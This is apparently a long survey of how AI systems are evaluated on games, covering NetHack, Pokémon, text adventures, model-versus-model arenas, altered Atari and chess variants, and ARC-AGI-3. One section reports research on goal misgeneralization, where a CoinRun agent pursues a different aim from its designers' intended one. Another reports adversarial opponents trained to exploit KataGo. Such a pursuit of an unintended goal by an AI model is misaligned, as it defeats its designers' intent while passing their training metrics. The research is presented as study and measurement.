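Software generates new maps for these games, so a model could know the rules but is unlikely to have memorised a particular level. The scores are only roughly comparable because Crafter gives credit for each of 22 achievements, while MiniHack gives none for an unfinished task. Google's Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's interface kept rejecting the game's harmless text as unsafe.

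Some failures look like poor planning. No model solved Boxoban, a MiniHack version of Sokoban with four boulders. The whole puzzle fits on one screen, so a player doesn't need to remember much, although a model could still misread the map.

The cause of other failures is less clear. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, the player searches up to 40 rooms for a coin. GPT-4o found it in only one of 20 attempts, and models often wandered back into rooms they had already searched. Paglieri and colleagues describe this as a weakness in exploration, but the harness may have caused some of it. The harness showed each model only its last 16 observations, and the shortest route to the coin took 20 steps, so even a player taking that route would no longer have seen its first rooms in the history by the time it reached the coin.

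### When a picture makes play worse

Paglieri and colleagues also gave seven models a picture of the current screen in addition to the text description. TextWorld has no pictures, so the published averages cover six games without images but only five with them. Over the same five games, the averages are:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
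| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |

Five of the seven models did worse with the picture. They still had the full text, so the picture must have misled or distracted them. This is clearer evidence of a perception problem than a low score from images alone, which could also come from bad planning.

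Unfamiliar graphics don't seem to be the reason. The researchers redrew Crafter with the 3D graphics of Minecraft, which models had probably seen often in training, and most scores fell slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 37.3% to 25.5%.

The strongest models of 2026 can play well from images. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Han and colleagues' image-based harness. Neither result compares images with text in the same game, so a smaller penalty for images could remain.

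### Knowing a rule and following it

GPT-4o's deaths from rotten food in NetHack are an example of what Paglieri and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. To study it, they asked seven models five questions outside the game, such as what happens if a NetHack player eats too much or climbs the stairs on the first level. Climbing those stairs leaves the dungeon and ends the game at once. They then checked whether each model made these mistakes when playing.

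The results for rotten food fit the idea of a gap between what models know and how they play. Five of the seven models ate it, although all five had concluded in the questionnaire that a player should avoid it. The stairs are a weaker example, because most of the models that left the dungeon early didn't know the consequence or only half understood it. Six models left on the first level, but only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had both described the consequence correctly and concluded that leaving was a bad idea. Three of the others got the facts wrong, and Llama 3.1 70B knew the facts but didn't draw the right conclusion.

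Limited memory may also have contributed to the deaths from rotten food. Corpses in NetHack go bad some time after the kill, so a player needs to remember when the monster died. With only 16 observations in view, a model could know this rule but be unable to tell whether a corpse was too old to eat. An evaluator could separate the two causes by showing the age of each corpse on the screen. If a model still ate old ones, it would be failing to use a rule it knew.

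It is hard to tell whether current models still have this gap, because newer harnesses include reminders. The NetHack prompt that Fox and colleagues used in 2026 tells the model never to take the first level's upward stairs and to eat only fresh or known-safe corpses. Models that play well with this prompt might not follow these rules without it. Reminders didn't always help in 2024, however, when some models died from overeating even though the prompt advised against it.

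### NetHack since 2024

At least one model can now get past the start of NetHack. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra had the best single run on the BALROG leaderboard, with a progression score of 20.6%. The score estimates how often people who get that far go on to win. This was the best of five runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 average of 1.6%, but the best run in 2024 only reached the third level of the dungeon.

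GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in its best first attempt with the searchable record of play that Fox and colleagues built. When it kept the record while replaying the same dungeon, its best attempt reached 40.8%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 37.9% in the same way. Several series of attempts began below 5% and later rose to between 20% and 40%, whereas models without the record mostly stayed near the bottom of the scale. Some of this improvement must come from learning the dungeon's layout, which didn't change between attempts. The results show that a record helps a model use its experience, but not that the model would play a new dungeon better.

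None of these runs finished the game, and a typical first attempt was still poor. One reason is that models struggle to carry out a simple intention through a long series of small moves. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote 78 small programs, or skills, for NetHack tasks such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and leaving a shop. Each skill plays a series of moves and hands control back when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as an injury.

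The researchers compared players that could use single game commands, skills, or both. All received the same kind of text description and the same help remembering maps and possessions. GPT-5 reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 3% of its games with single commands and in 84% with skills.

The table gives averages over 14 models without extra training, along with the results for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after reinforcement learning on NetHack:

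| Actions available | Progression, 14 models | Cost per game | Qwen3.5-4B before training | Qwen3.5-4B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 0.69% | $4.35 | 0.29% | 1.94% |
| Both | 1.88% | $1.36 | 0.94% | 3.64% |
| Skills | 1.98% | $0.59 | 1.49% | 4.36% |

GPT-5 had the same knowledge of NetHack in every condition, so its poor results with single commands can't be due to a lack of general knowledge. Skills cut the number of decisions a model makes to about a fifth, which leaves fewer chances for error. But they also contain some of their programmers' knowledge of the game. One skill, for instance, is a program for leaving a shop, so the model doesn't have to work out how to leave without angering the shopkeeper. The experiment doesn't separate this help from the benefit of making fewer decisions.

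Shorter tasks in MiniHack show more clearly what skills fix. With skills, GPT-5 almost always found its way through corridors and rooms. On a task that involved picking up a wand and using it in a fight, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%. On the hardest quest, which combines navigation, fighting and the use of several items, it rose from zero to only 25%. Reliable movement was therefore not enough when the model needed a longer plan, although the skill library may also have lacked a skill the model needed.

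Skills can also get a player stuck. In one game, GPT-5 wandered into a vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for dropping gold, and the model made several useless calls before it switched to single commands, dropped the gold and walked out. When the researchers removed parts of the library, players with both skills and single commands coped better than players with skills alone, but they cost more than twice as much to run.

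Cupiał and colleagues report that training increased how deep the models got in the game 7.2 times as much with skills as with single commands, averaged over Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The gain in progression was only about 1.5 times as large with skills. Progression also counts the character's experience level, so the models using single commands probably improved by fighting on the first levels without going much deeper.

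### Finishing Pokémon

In 2025, Pokémon Red and Blue, two versions of one game from the 1990s, became a popular test of how well models play long games. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and has to beat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, before the final battles. Walkthroughs are easy to find online, so a model will have read a lot about what to do. The hard part is keeping track of its position and carrying out plans over thousands of steps.

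TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* recounts that Anthropic used the game to show what a new Claude model could do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then finished Pokémon Blue on a livestream, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*. Joel Z, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built the harness and ran the stream. At one point Gemini had five badges and the next best model had three. A Google manager who announced this added that the other model used a different harness, so the badge counts don't show which model played better.

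OpenAI's models provide a closer comparison. TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* reports that o3 needed 18,184 steps to finish Pokémon Red and GPT-5 needed 6,470, though the best human players are still much faster. TweakTown attributes the improvement to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning. The step counts can't confirm this, because misreading a wall, forgetting a door and choosing a bad route all waste steps.

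The harness also gave GPT-5 a small map, which showed the model where it was and helped it remember places, according to Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. Finishing the game with this map is weaker evidence of memory and perception than finishing it from the screen alone.

GPT-5 took 3,985 steps to win its first four badges, while o3 took more than 10,000. If the two outlets count steps in the same way, both models spent over half their steps on the first four badges and the rest on the other four and the final battles. This suggests that neither model played much worse as the record of play grew longer, but it is only a rough sign because the two halves of the game differ in length and difficulty.

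In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. This is better evidence about perception, because the model received only images and had to find walls, doors and menu options by itself. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the model took or how many mistakes it made. People have written guides to FireRed for about twenty years, so the result is also weak evidence about whether the model could have worked out the game without having read about it.

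### Text adventures and false memories

Text adventures don't require a model to read a screen, because the game describes a place in words and the player types what to do next. *TextQuests* (2025) tests models on classic text adventures. It allows no outside tools, and the model has to learn by trial and error within a single long session.

Hugging Face's *TextQuests* reports that models began to misremember what had happened as their sessions grew longer. They recalled picking up items when they hadn't, went round in loops, and repeated earlier actions when they needed a new plan. An evaluator can identify a false memory by comparing the model's account with the transcript. If the transcript is still in the model's input, the model had the correct information and failed to use it. In BALROG's Coin Collector, by contrast, the harness had often deleted the information the model needed.

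Thinking harder at every step is an inefficient remedy, because a model may score well but use far more computation than necessary. Many steps in an adventure only involve walking to the next room, and Hugging Face argues that a good player should save its reasoning for the steps that need it.

Newer models have made progress, including on an adventure with no published walkthrough. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes its author's own game, which has ten rooms and requires three keys to get out. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank next door. The author began publishing results in April 2026, and for months no model finished the game.

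Anthropic's Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but didn't get out. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the game. The model's harness kept a log of actions and a map of causes and effects, and made the model choose actions that would test its current theories. The author had also changed the harness the night before, so the success may not be due to the model alone.

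This small game is a useful check on the Pokémon results. Models finished a very large, well-documented game in 2025, but they could not finish a new one with ten rooms until the middle of 2026. Better memory for places can't fully explain that difference, since ten rooms are easy to record. In the rotating room, the models had to discover a mechanism that no guide had described.

### Slay the Spire and learning from practice

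Slay the Spire 2 is a larger test of play without a guide. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes it as a card game that came out in March 2026. In each battle, the player draws cards and spends limited energy to play them. Between battles, the player chooses a route and adds cards to the deck. A good player has to plan for later battles as well as the current one, and a strong card may be a poor choice if it doesn't fit the rest of the deck.

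GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends on 16 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, so it shouldn't contain guides written after the game came out. OpenAI nevertheless reports that the model beat one of the game's daily challenges in a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick. The challenge was randomised, so the model couldn't win by copying a recorded sequence of moves. The model had also beaten the original Slay the Spire by operating a computer through Codex.

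The win shows that the model did not need guides to this game in its training data, though it could still draw on what it knew about the first Slay the Spire. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the model made, and one victory can't show how often it would win.

A related ability is getting better at a game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign of this in tests with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By default, a model plays ten times in a row, and its score is the better of its last two results. The prompt explains this scoring, so the model can use the first eight games to experiment. Epoch AI encourages models to take notes, because notes are their only way to keep specific details when the harness summarises a long history.

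In NetHack, by contrast, models with a searchable record improved from one attempt to the next. The type of memory may explain part of the difference, since notes leave out details that a complete record keeps. But the experiments used different games, and in NetHack the model could reuse a map of the same dungeon. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give the same models a complete record in Earthborne Rangers.

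### Playing against other models

When models play each other, each faces opponents that respond to its moves. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, and Google DeepMind run Game Arena, a platform for such contests. It opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament between eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Opus. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the tournament was a knockout with up to four games per match, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. Chessdom reports that o3 won.

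A knockout is a poor way to rank players because it has few games and one unlucky match can eliminate a good player. Eight models play seven matches of up to four games each, or at most 28 games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking instead comes from a separate competition in which every model plays every other. Google planned more than a hundred games for each pair. Chessdom reports more than 40, which still makes over 1,100 games in total.

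The models received the chess positions as text, with no tools and no way to check whether a move was legal before they played it. A model that plays an illegal move may not know the rule, may have lost track of a piece, or may have written a legal move in the wrong format. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by listing the legal moves, as Lesort and colleagues did in their 2026 chess puzzles. Models still failed most of these puzzles, so finding a legal move is a small part of playing chess well.

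In early 2026, Game Arena added two games with hidden information, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. A model has to compare what players claim with how they vote, and persuade its teammates. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second at Werewolf on 22 January 2026. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they also led the platform's other rankings then. These rankings predate GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5, so they don't show which current model plays best.

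Poker shows what hidden information adds. Game Arena chose heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players with no cap on the size of a bet. Suppose the pot is $P$, the opponent bets $b$ in the final round, and a player thinks it has the better hand with probability $p$. If it pays $b$ to see the opponent's cards, it wins $P+b$ when it is right and loses $b$ when it is wrong. Paying is worthwhile if

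$$p(P+b) > (1-p)b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{b}{P+2b}$$

If the pot holds 100 and the opponent bets 50, the player should call if its chance of winning is above 25%. This arithmetic is easy, and a static benchmark could test it. Estimating the chance of winning is harder, because it depends on how this opponent bets with good and bad hands.

If the opponent never bluffs, the player can safely fold whenever it bets, but if it bluffs too often, the player should always call. In the simplest case, where a bluff always loses to the player's hand and a serious bet always beats it, the opponent does best to bluff in exactly 25% of its bets. A model that always plays the same cards the same way gives its opponent information, so it needs to vary its play. No single move is then correct, so an evaluator has to judge the model's play over many hands.

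A good player can lose repeatedly through bad luck with the cards, so evaluators need more hands to compare players. They can reduce the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice and having the players swap seats the second time. Even then, a model that beats one opponent may only have found a weakness in that opponent's play.

*BotzoneBench* (2026) has models play a fixed set of game-playing programs of graded strength instead of each other. It covers eight games, from chess and Reversi, where both players see everything, to mahjong and Texas hold'em, where they don't. Because the opponents stay the same, results from different years are easier to compare. Adding a model also takes fewer pairings. If 20 models have all played each other, a twenty-first needs 20 new pairings per game, but with five graded programs per game it would need only five. The programs must play in varied enough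 ways, because a model could learn to beat one predictable program without getting better at the game.

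## What happens when a familiar game is altered

A player can do well at a familiar game because it understands how the game works or because it has learned habits that happen to succeed there. To find out which, researchers change one feature of the game, such as the position of an object or the way a piece moves, and measure how much worse the player does. A player that understands the game should cope with the change.

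This test is fair only if the altered game is no harder than the original for someone who knows about the change. Let $J(G)$ be the player's score in the original game $G$ and $J(G')$ its score in the altered game $G'$, and let $V$ be the score an informed expert would get in each. The player's loss then has two parts:

$$J(G)-J(G') = \underbrace{\big[V(G)-V(G')\big]}_{\text{added difficulty}} + \underbrace{\big[(V(G')-J(G'))-(V(G)-J(G))\big]}_{\text{growth in the player's shortfall}}$$

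Only the second part is evidence about the player. The change should also affect just one thing. If a researcher moves an object and recolours it at the same time, a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

### Atari games with small changes

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a neural network on the standard game with A3C, a reinforcement learning method, and tested it on variants without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. These are the average scores:

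| Variant | Change | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Random target | Bricks reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The offset paddle is the fairest of these tests, because raising the paddle slightly hardly changes the difficulty. The Schema Network scored a little higher on it than the 36.3 it scored on standard Breakout. The other variants require new skills, such as aiming around a wall or choosing which ball to save, so low scores on them are partly due to the games being harder.

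Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so their results don't show how far its score dropped. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that an A3C player scored over 400 points on standard Breakout and at most 3 on variants with the same dynamics.

Neither experiment tested people, but Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They looked for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that trained AI players use the opponent's position to judge where the ball is. One altered version keeps the opponent still while the ball approaches the player. The ball is just as visible as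 before, so the change doesn't disadvantage a player that watches it.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. From the original to the altered version, average human scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The AI players had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or over 900 hours of play. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Players that receive a list of objects instead of an image coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores.

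The comparison favours people. They always played the altered game last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the AI players' training had ended. This may explain some of the human gains, but not why the AI players got worse at games that had become easier. A player can also still be competent after a large drop. Over a wider set of altered games, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert humans on the originals.

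### A skilled player with the wrong aim

A player can also keep its skill in an altered game and use it for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a player on CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level and is the only source of reward. They then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The player still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

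In goal misgeneralisation, the player remains capable in the new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. In a capability failure, the player would instead die or get stuck.

The training score could not have revealed the problem. Let $R$ be a reward for getting the coin and $R'$ an equal reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level the two are in the same place, so for any policy $\pi$:

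$$J_R(\pi) = J_{R'}(\pi)$$

A player that seeks coins scores the same as one that runs to the right, because the coin is at the end of every training level. New levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end, so the tiny generalisation gap that Cobbe and colleagues measured doesn't show which aim the player learned.

Even the score on altered levels can hide the failure, since a player running right often hits the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained player got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline player. The difference may only reflect the trained player's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by counting how often the player reached the end *without* the coin. They also made the end wall passable to check whether the player was heading for the wall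 or simply moving right. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

More varied training largely solves the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the player to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained a player to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

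The CoinRun player may not have misunderstood anything, since the training levels never showed which of the two aims the designers intended. A person would probably go for the coin, but mainly because people have learned from other games that coins are worth collecting. In another experiment, a player trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made that choice wrong. These experiments are stronger evidence that designers cannot infer a player's aim from its score than that the players reasoned badly.

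### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Researchers can also keep the rules the same and change the opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network on any position while planning its moves.

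The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. The strategy also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer.

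This meets the fairness condition in one respect, since novices can easily learn to defend against the trick. But the opponent had practised specifically against KataGo, and few human players face such targeted preparation. The opponent's win rate therefore measures KataGo's worst case and doesn't cast doubt on its ordinary strength. KataGo's judgement is excellent in positions from its games against itself, but that skill did not carry over to rings of stones.

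Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The updated program never lost to the original opponent, but a retrained opponent won 92% of games after using 8% as much computation as the defence. A later opponent won 56% against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move.
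- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same level of search. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that developers originally made for images, with a transformer, the design behind language models. The ring attack worked on that too.

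The first two defences gave partial protection, because new attacks succeeded less often when KataGo searched more. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences a person would barely notice. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

### A game that its developers keep changing

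Researchers invented the changes in the Atari and CoinRun experiments, but commercial games also change when their developers publish updates. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows an AI player, SpireZero, through two updates to the card game Slay the Spire 2. SpireZero learned only from its own games and wins 73% of the time at the highest difficulty. The researchers could have it play exactly the same games before and after an update, and could undo each change separately to isolate its effect.

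The first update altered 57 cards, 69 other items and 35 monsters, and made SpireZero perform up to 10 percentage points worse, depending on the character it played. For one character, the Ironclad, almost all of the drop came from the change to a single card, Forgotten Ritual. The card used to give the player energy whenever it was played, but after the update it did so only if another card had left the fight that turn. Restoring the old rule recovered all 10 points.

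SpireZero returned to its old level after three to five more hours of training. A player that knew the new version could therefore do as well as before, so the drop in performance was not simply due to a harder game. Some of the recovery may have been ordinary improvement, because the update arrived midway through training.

SpireZero recovered by no longer picking the card rather than by learning to use it under the new rule. When the researchers restored the card's old rule, SpireZero turned it down all 156 times it was offered. Its tendency to pick the card had halved within about 35 million decisions after the update, but took 400 to 500 million decisions to return to half its original level. A player that learns only from its own choices gets little evidence about options it no longer tries.

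The second update affected 40 cards, and the win rate with another character, the Fool, fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, SpireZero had regained only 10 of the 34 percentage points it lost. Without a player that has mastered the new version, it is hard to know how much of the remaining loss comes from SpireZero still playing as it did in the old version and how much from the game being harder.

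### New rules for language models

Researchers can tell a language model about a change, which they could not do with SpireZero or KataGo, so an altered game can test whether the model follows a rule it has just read when the rule conflicts with what it has usually seen. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this method on 11 tasks, including chess. They swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked models whether four-move openings were legal. For example, moving a knight to f3 is one of the most common first moves in ordinary chess, but after the swap no white knight can reach that square in one move.

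When researchers changed where the knights and bishops start in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether moves were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. To check that it understood the change, they also asked it where those pieces started, and it got every answer right. The task covers only the legality of moves, so a model could pass it and still play badly. In the card game SET, players look for three cards that match in certain ways. When the researchers reversed the rule for one feature of the cards, GPT-4's accuracy at completing a set fell from 100% to 61%.

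Some networks cope better. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer trained on chess games. The transformer kept choosing legal moves in positions that could never have occurred in its training data. It also partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, although programs that search ahead did better.

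Newer language models still have trouble when an old habit conflicts with a new rule. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, a variant in which each capture sets off an explosion that destroys adjacent pieces. The models chose moves in 200 positions under both atomic and standard rules. Their moves reduced the chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard ones. More reasoning reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Sometimes a model correctly worked out that a move would fail because of an explosion and then played it anyway. This is another example of the knowing-doing gap that Paglieri and colleagues described.

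These results describe a worst case, because Co and Konuganti chose only positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible mistake in atomic chess. The difference did not appear without this filter. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* explains that researchers can adjust how strongly the two sets of rules conflict. The same positions may also be easier under ordinary rules, where habits from another game don't mislead players. Testing people who know both games would show how much of the difference comes from the positions themselves.

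*SciGame* (2026) applied the method to scientific discovery games, with models up to GPT-6 Astra. A model has to find the law behind a set of measurements, which is either a real scientific law or an altered one. On the Historical tasks, nine models given preset measurements found 58.6% of the real laws on average, but none of the altered laws under strict scoring. On the Temporal tasks, the average fell from 21.3% for real laws to 8.9% for altered ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on the altered Temporal laws when it could choose its own measurements, but still found only 16.7%.

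*SciGame* suggests that familiar knowledge stops models from accepting the altered laws. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that knowledge helped with the real laws. A model that knows a law can recognise it from a few measurements, but it has to work out an altered one from scratch. Four measurements were enough to identify many of the real laws but not the altered ones. The drop may therefore not show that knowledge made the altered laws harder to find.

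### Games with new names

Researchers can also change only the words. If they rename the pieces and actions consistently, every position and legal move stays the same, so a player that relies purely on the rules should do equally well. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with formal descriptions of 35 games and asked models to work out the state of the game after one or more moves. Replacing meaningful names with random strings did not significantly affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b did significantly worse. Llama 3.3 70B's results also stayed about the same, but only because it did badly with either set of names.

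A model can also do equally well on an altered game because it recognises the original. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had models play 100 games of each version of noughts and crosses. One version replaced the X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. The models played about as well as before, and their reasoning showed that they often recognised the game from its rules, so they could use any strategy they remembered.

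Such disguises are harder to see through in a complicated game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SpireBench, in which Lowe and Keemink renamed every term in the original Slay the Spire. The renaming affected how language models played, which showed that they relied partly on prior knowledge of the game. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that, with the normal names, the best of 20 models matched the average human player but were far behind experts. Renaming can also remove clues unrelated to memorised strategy, since an ordinary English name may hint at what a card does.

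The new names can themselves cause problems. *Lomekwi* (2026) compared naming schemes over 40 episodes each, with Claude Opus playing in identical worlds. Made-up words such as "mifkand" led the model to imagine a fantasy game with a "wardbane" for destroying a nonexistent magical barrier. Random strings were hard for the model to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. A drop in performance after renaming may therefore be due to the choice of names, so evaluators should try more than one scheme before attributing it to memorisation.

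### When people lose strength too

People also rely on what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) describes a game where the player must fetch a key and then open a door. Nearly everyone went to the key first. When the researchers replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key before the door. People took even longer when the pictures were misleading.

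This is a good reply to anyone who treats every drop in performance as a weakness peculiar to AI. It applies best to changes that remove information, because the people in that experiment did not know what the blocks stood for. Wu and colleagues argue that people who know the new rules can adapt if they have enough time, but did not test this. The reply is much weaker for changes that people handle easily, such as most of those in the Atari study. Even on Ms. Pac-Man, where human scores fell, the scores of all the AI players fell further.

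A drop in score on a fair test shows that part of the original score depended on the feature that changed, but not that the player had memorised particular games or positions. The CoinRun player's failure, for example, came from a general habit of running right. To test for memorised positions, researchers have to compare familiar positions with equally difficult unfamiliar ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions resembling those they probably saw in training and worse elsewhere, but it could not fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of tactical complexity.

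A model that does worse on an altered game may still have some general understanding. GPT-4 had to pick one card out of ten in the altered version of SET, and its score of 61% was far above chance. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on its altered version, which suggests that both tasks rely on some of the same ability.

Worked examples can also restore much of the performance a model loses when the rules change. In another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column counts to eight before carrying. It got 38.6% right without examples and 88.4% after seeing 16 of them, compared with nearly 100% in ordinary arithmetic. Testing only a model's first attempt at an altered game can therefore greatly underestimate how well it would play after some experience of the new rules.

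## What happens when the rules are unknown

Even an altered game keeps most of its old rules, but the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game isn't told any rules and sees only a board of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. In March 2026, no language model scored above about 0.5% on the hidden games. By November, the best one scored 81.2% with a plain harness, and several scored close to 100% when they could use their providers' memory features. Recordings of the early failures show where the models went wrong, and later experiments suggest how much the harness contributed to them.

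### Learning a game from nothing

ARC Prize divides the task into exploring, modelling how the game works, setting a goal and planning. In the public game cd82, the player has a container, some paint and a picture in the top-left corner of the board, and nothing explains what any of them is for. A successful player has to do roughly the following:

- Try the actions and watch what changes. ACTION3 turns the container, and ACTION5 applies paint.
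- Combine these effects into a rule, which is that the container's direction determines where the paint goes.
- Guess that the goal is to reproduce the picture in the corner. The game confirms this only by ending the level.
- Plan the turns and dips before making them, because every action counts towards the score.
- Take the rule to the next level, but not the exact moves.

The last step is difficult because the player has to decide which of its discoveries apply throughout the game and which applied only to the level it has just finished. A new level can change the layout, the objects and even what counts as winning, as Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) point out in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*.

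Later levels also build on earlier ones. In g50t, a game Fox and colleagues describe, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. A ghost can hold a switch open while the player goes somewhere else. Later levels need several ghosts, which move and teleport towards their switches, so the player has to plan each path with the next ones in mind.

### Three failures in 160 runs

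In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The team wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was hidden in the official test, so the team studied it in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

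The most common failure was to notice what an action did without turning that into a rule. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that ACTION3 turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen ACTION5 apply paint. It never worked out that it should aim the container and then dip it to copy the picture, and it scored zero. In cn04, it discovered at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and put it in place. It then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row of the board for progress.

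Models also mistook new games for ones they knew, even though the designers had kept recognisable pictures out of the games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, where the player has to transform a symbol to match a target, as a version of Breakout. It interpreted cd82 in terms of falling sand and Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. Other comparisons included Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. Such comparisons can be useful, but here the models based a complete theory of the game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted actions testing features that did not exist.

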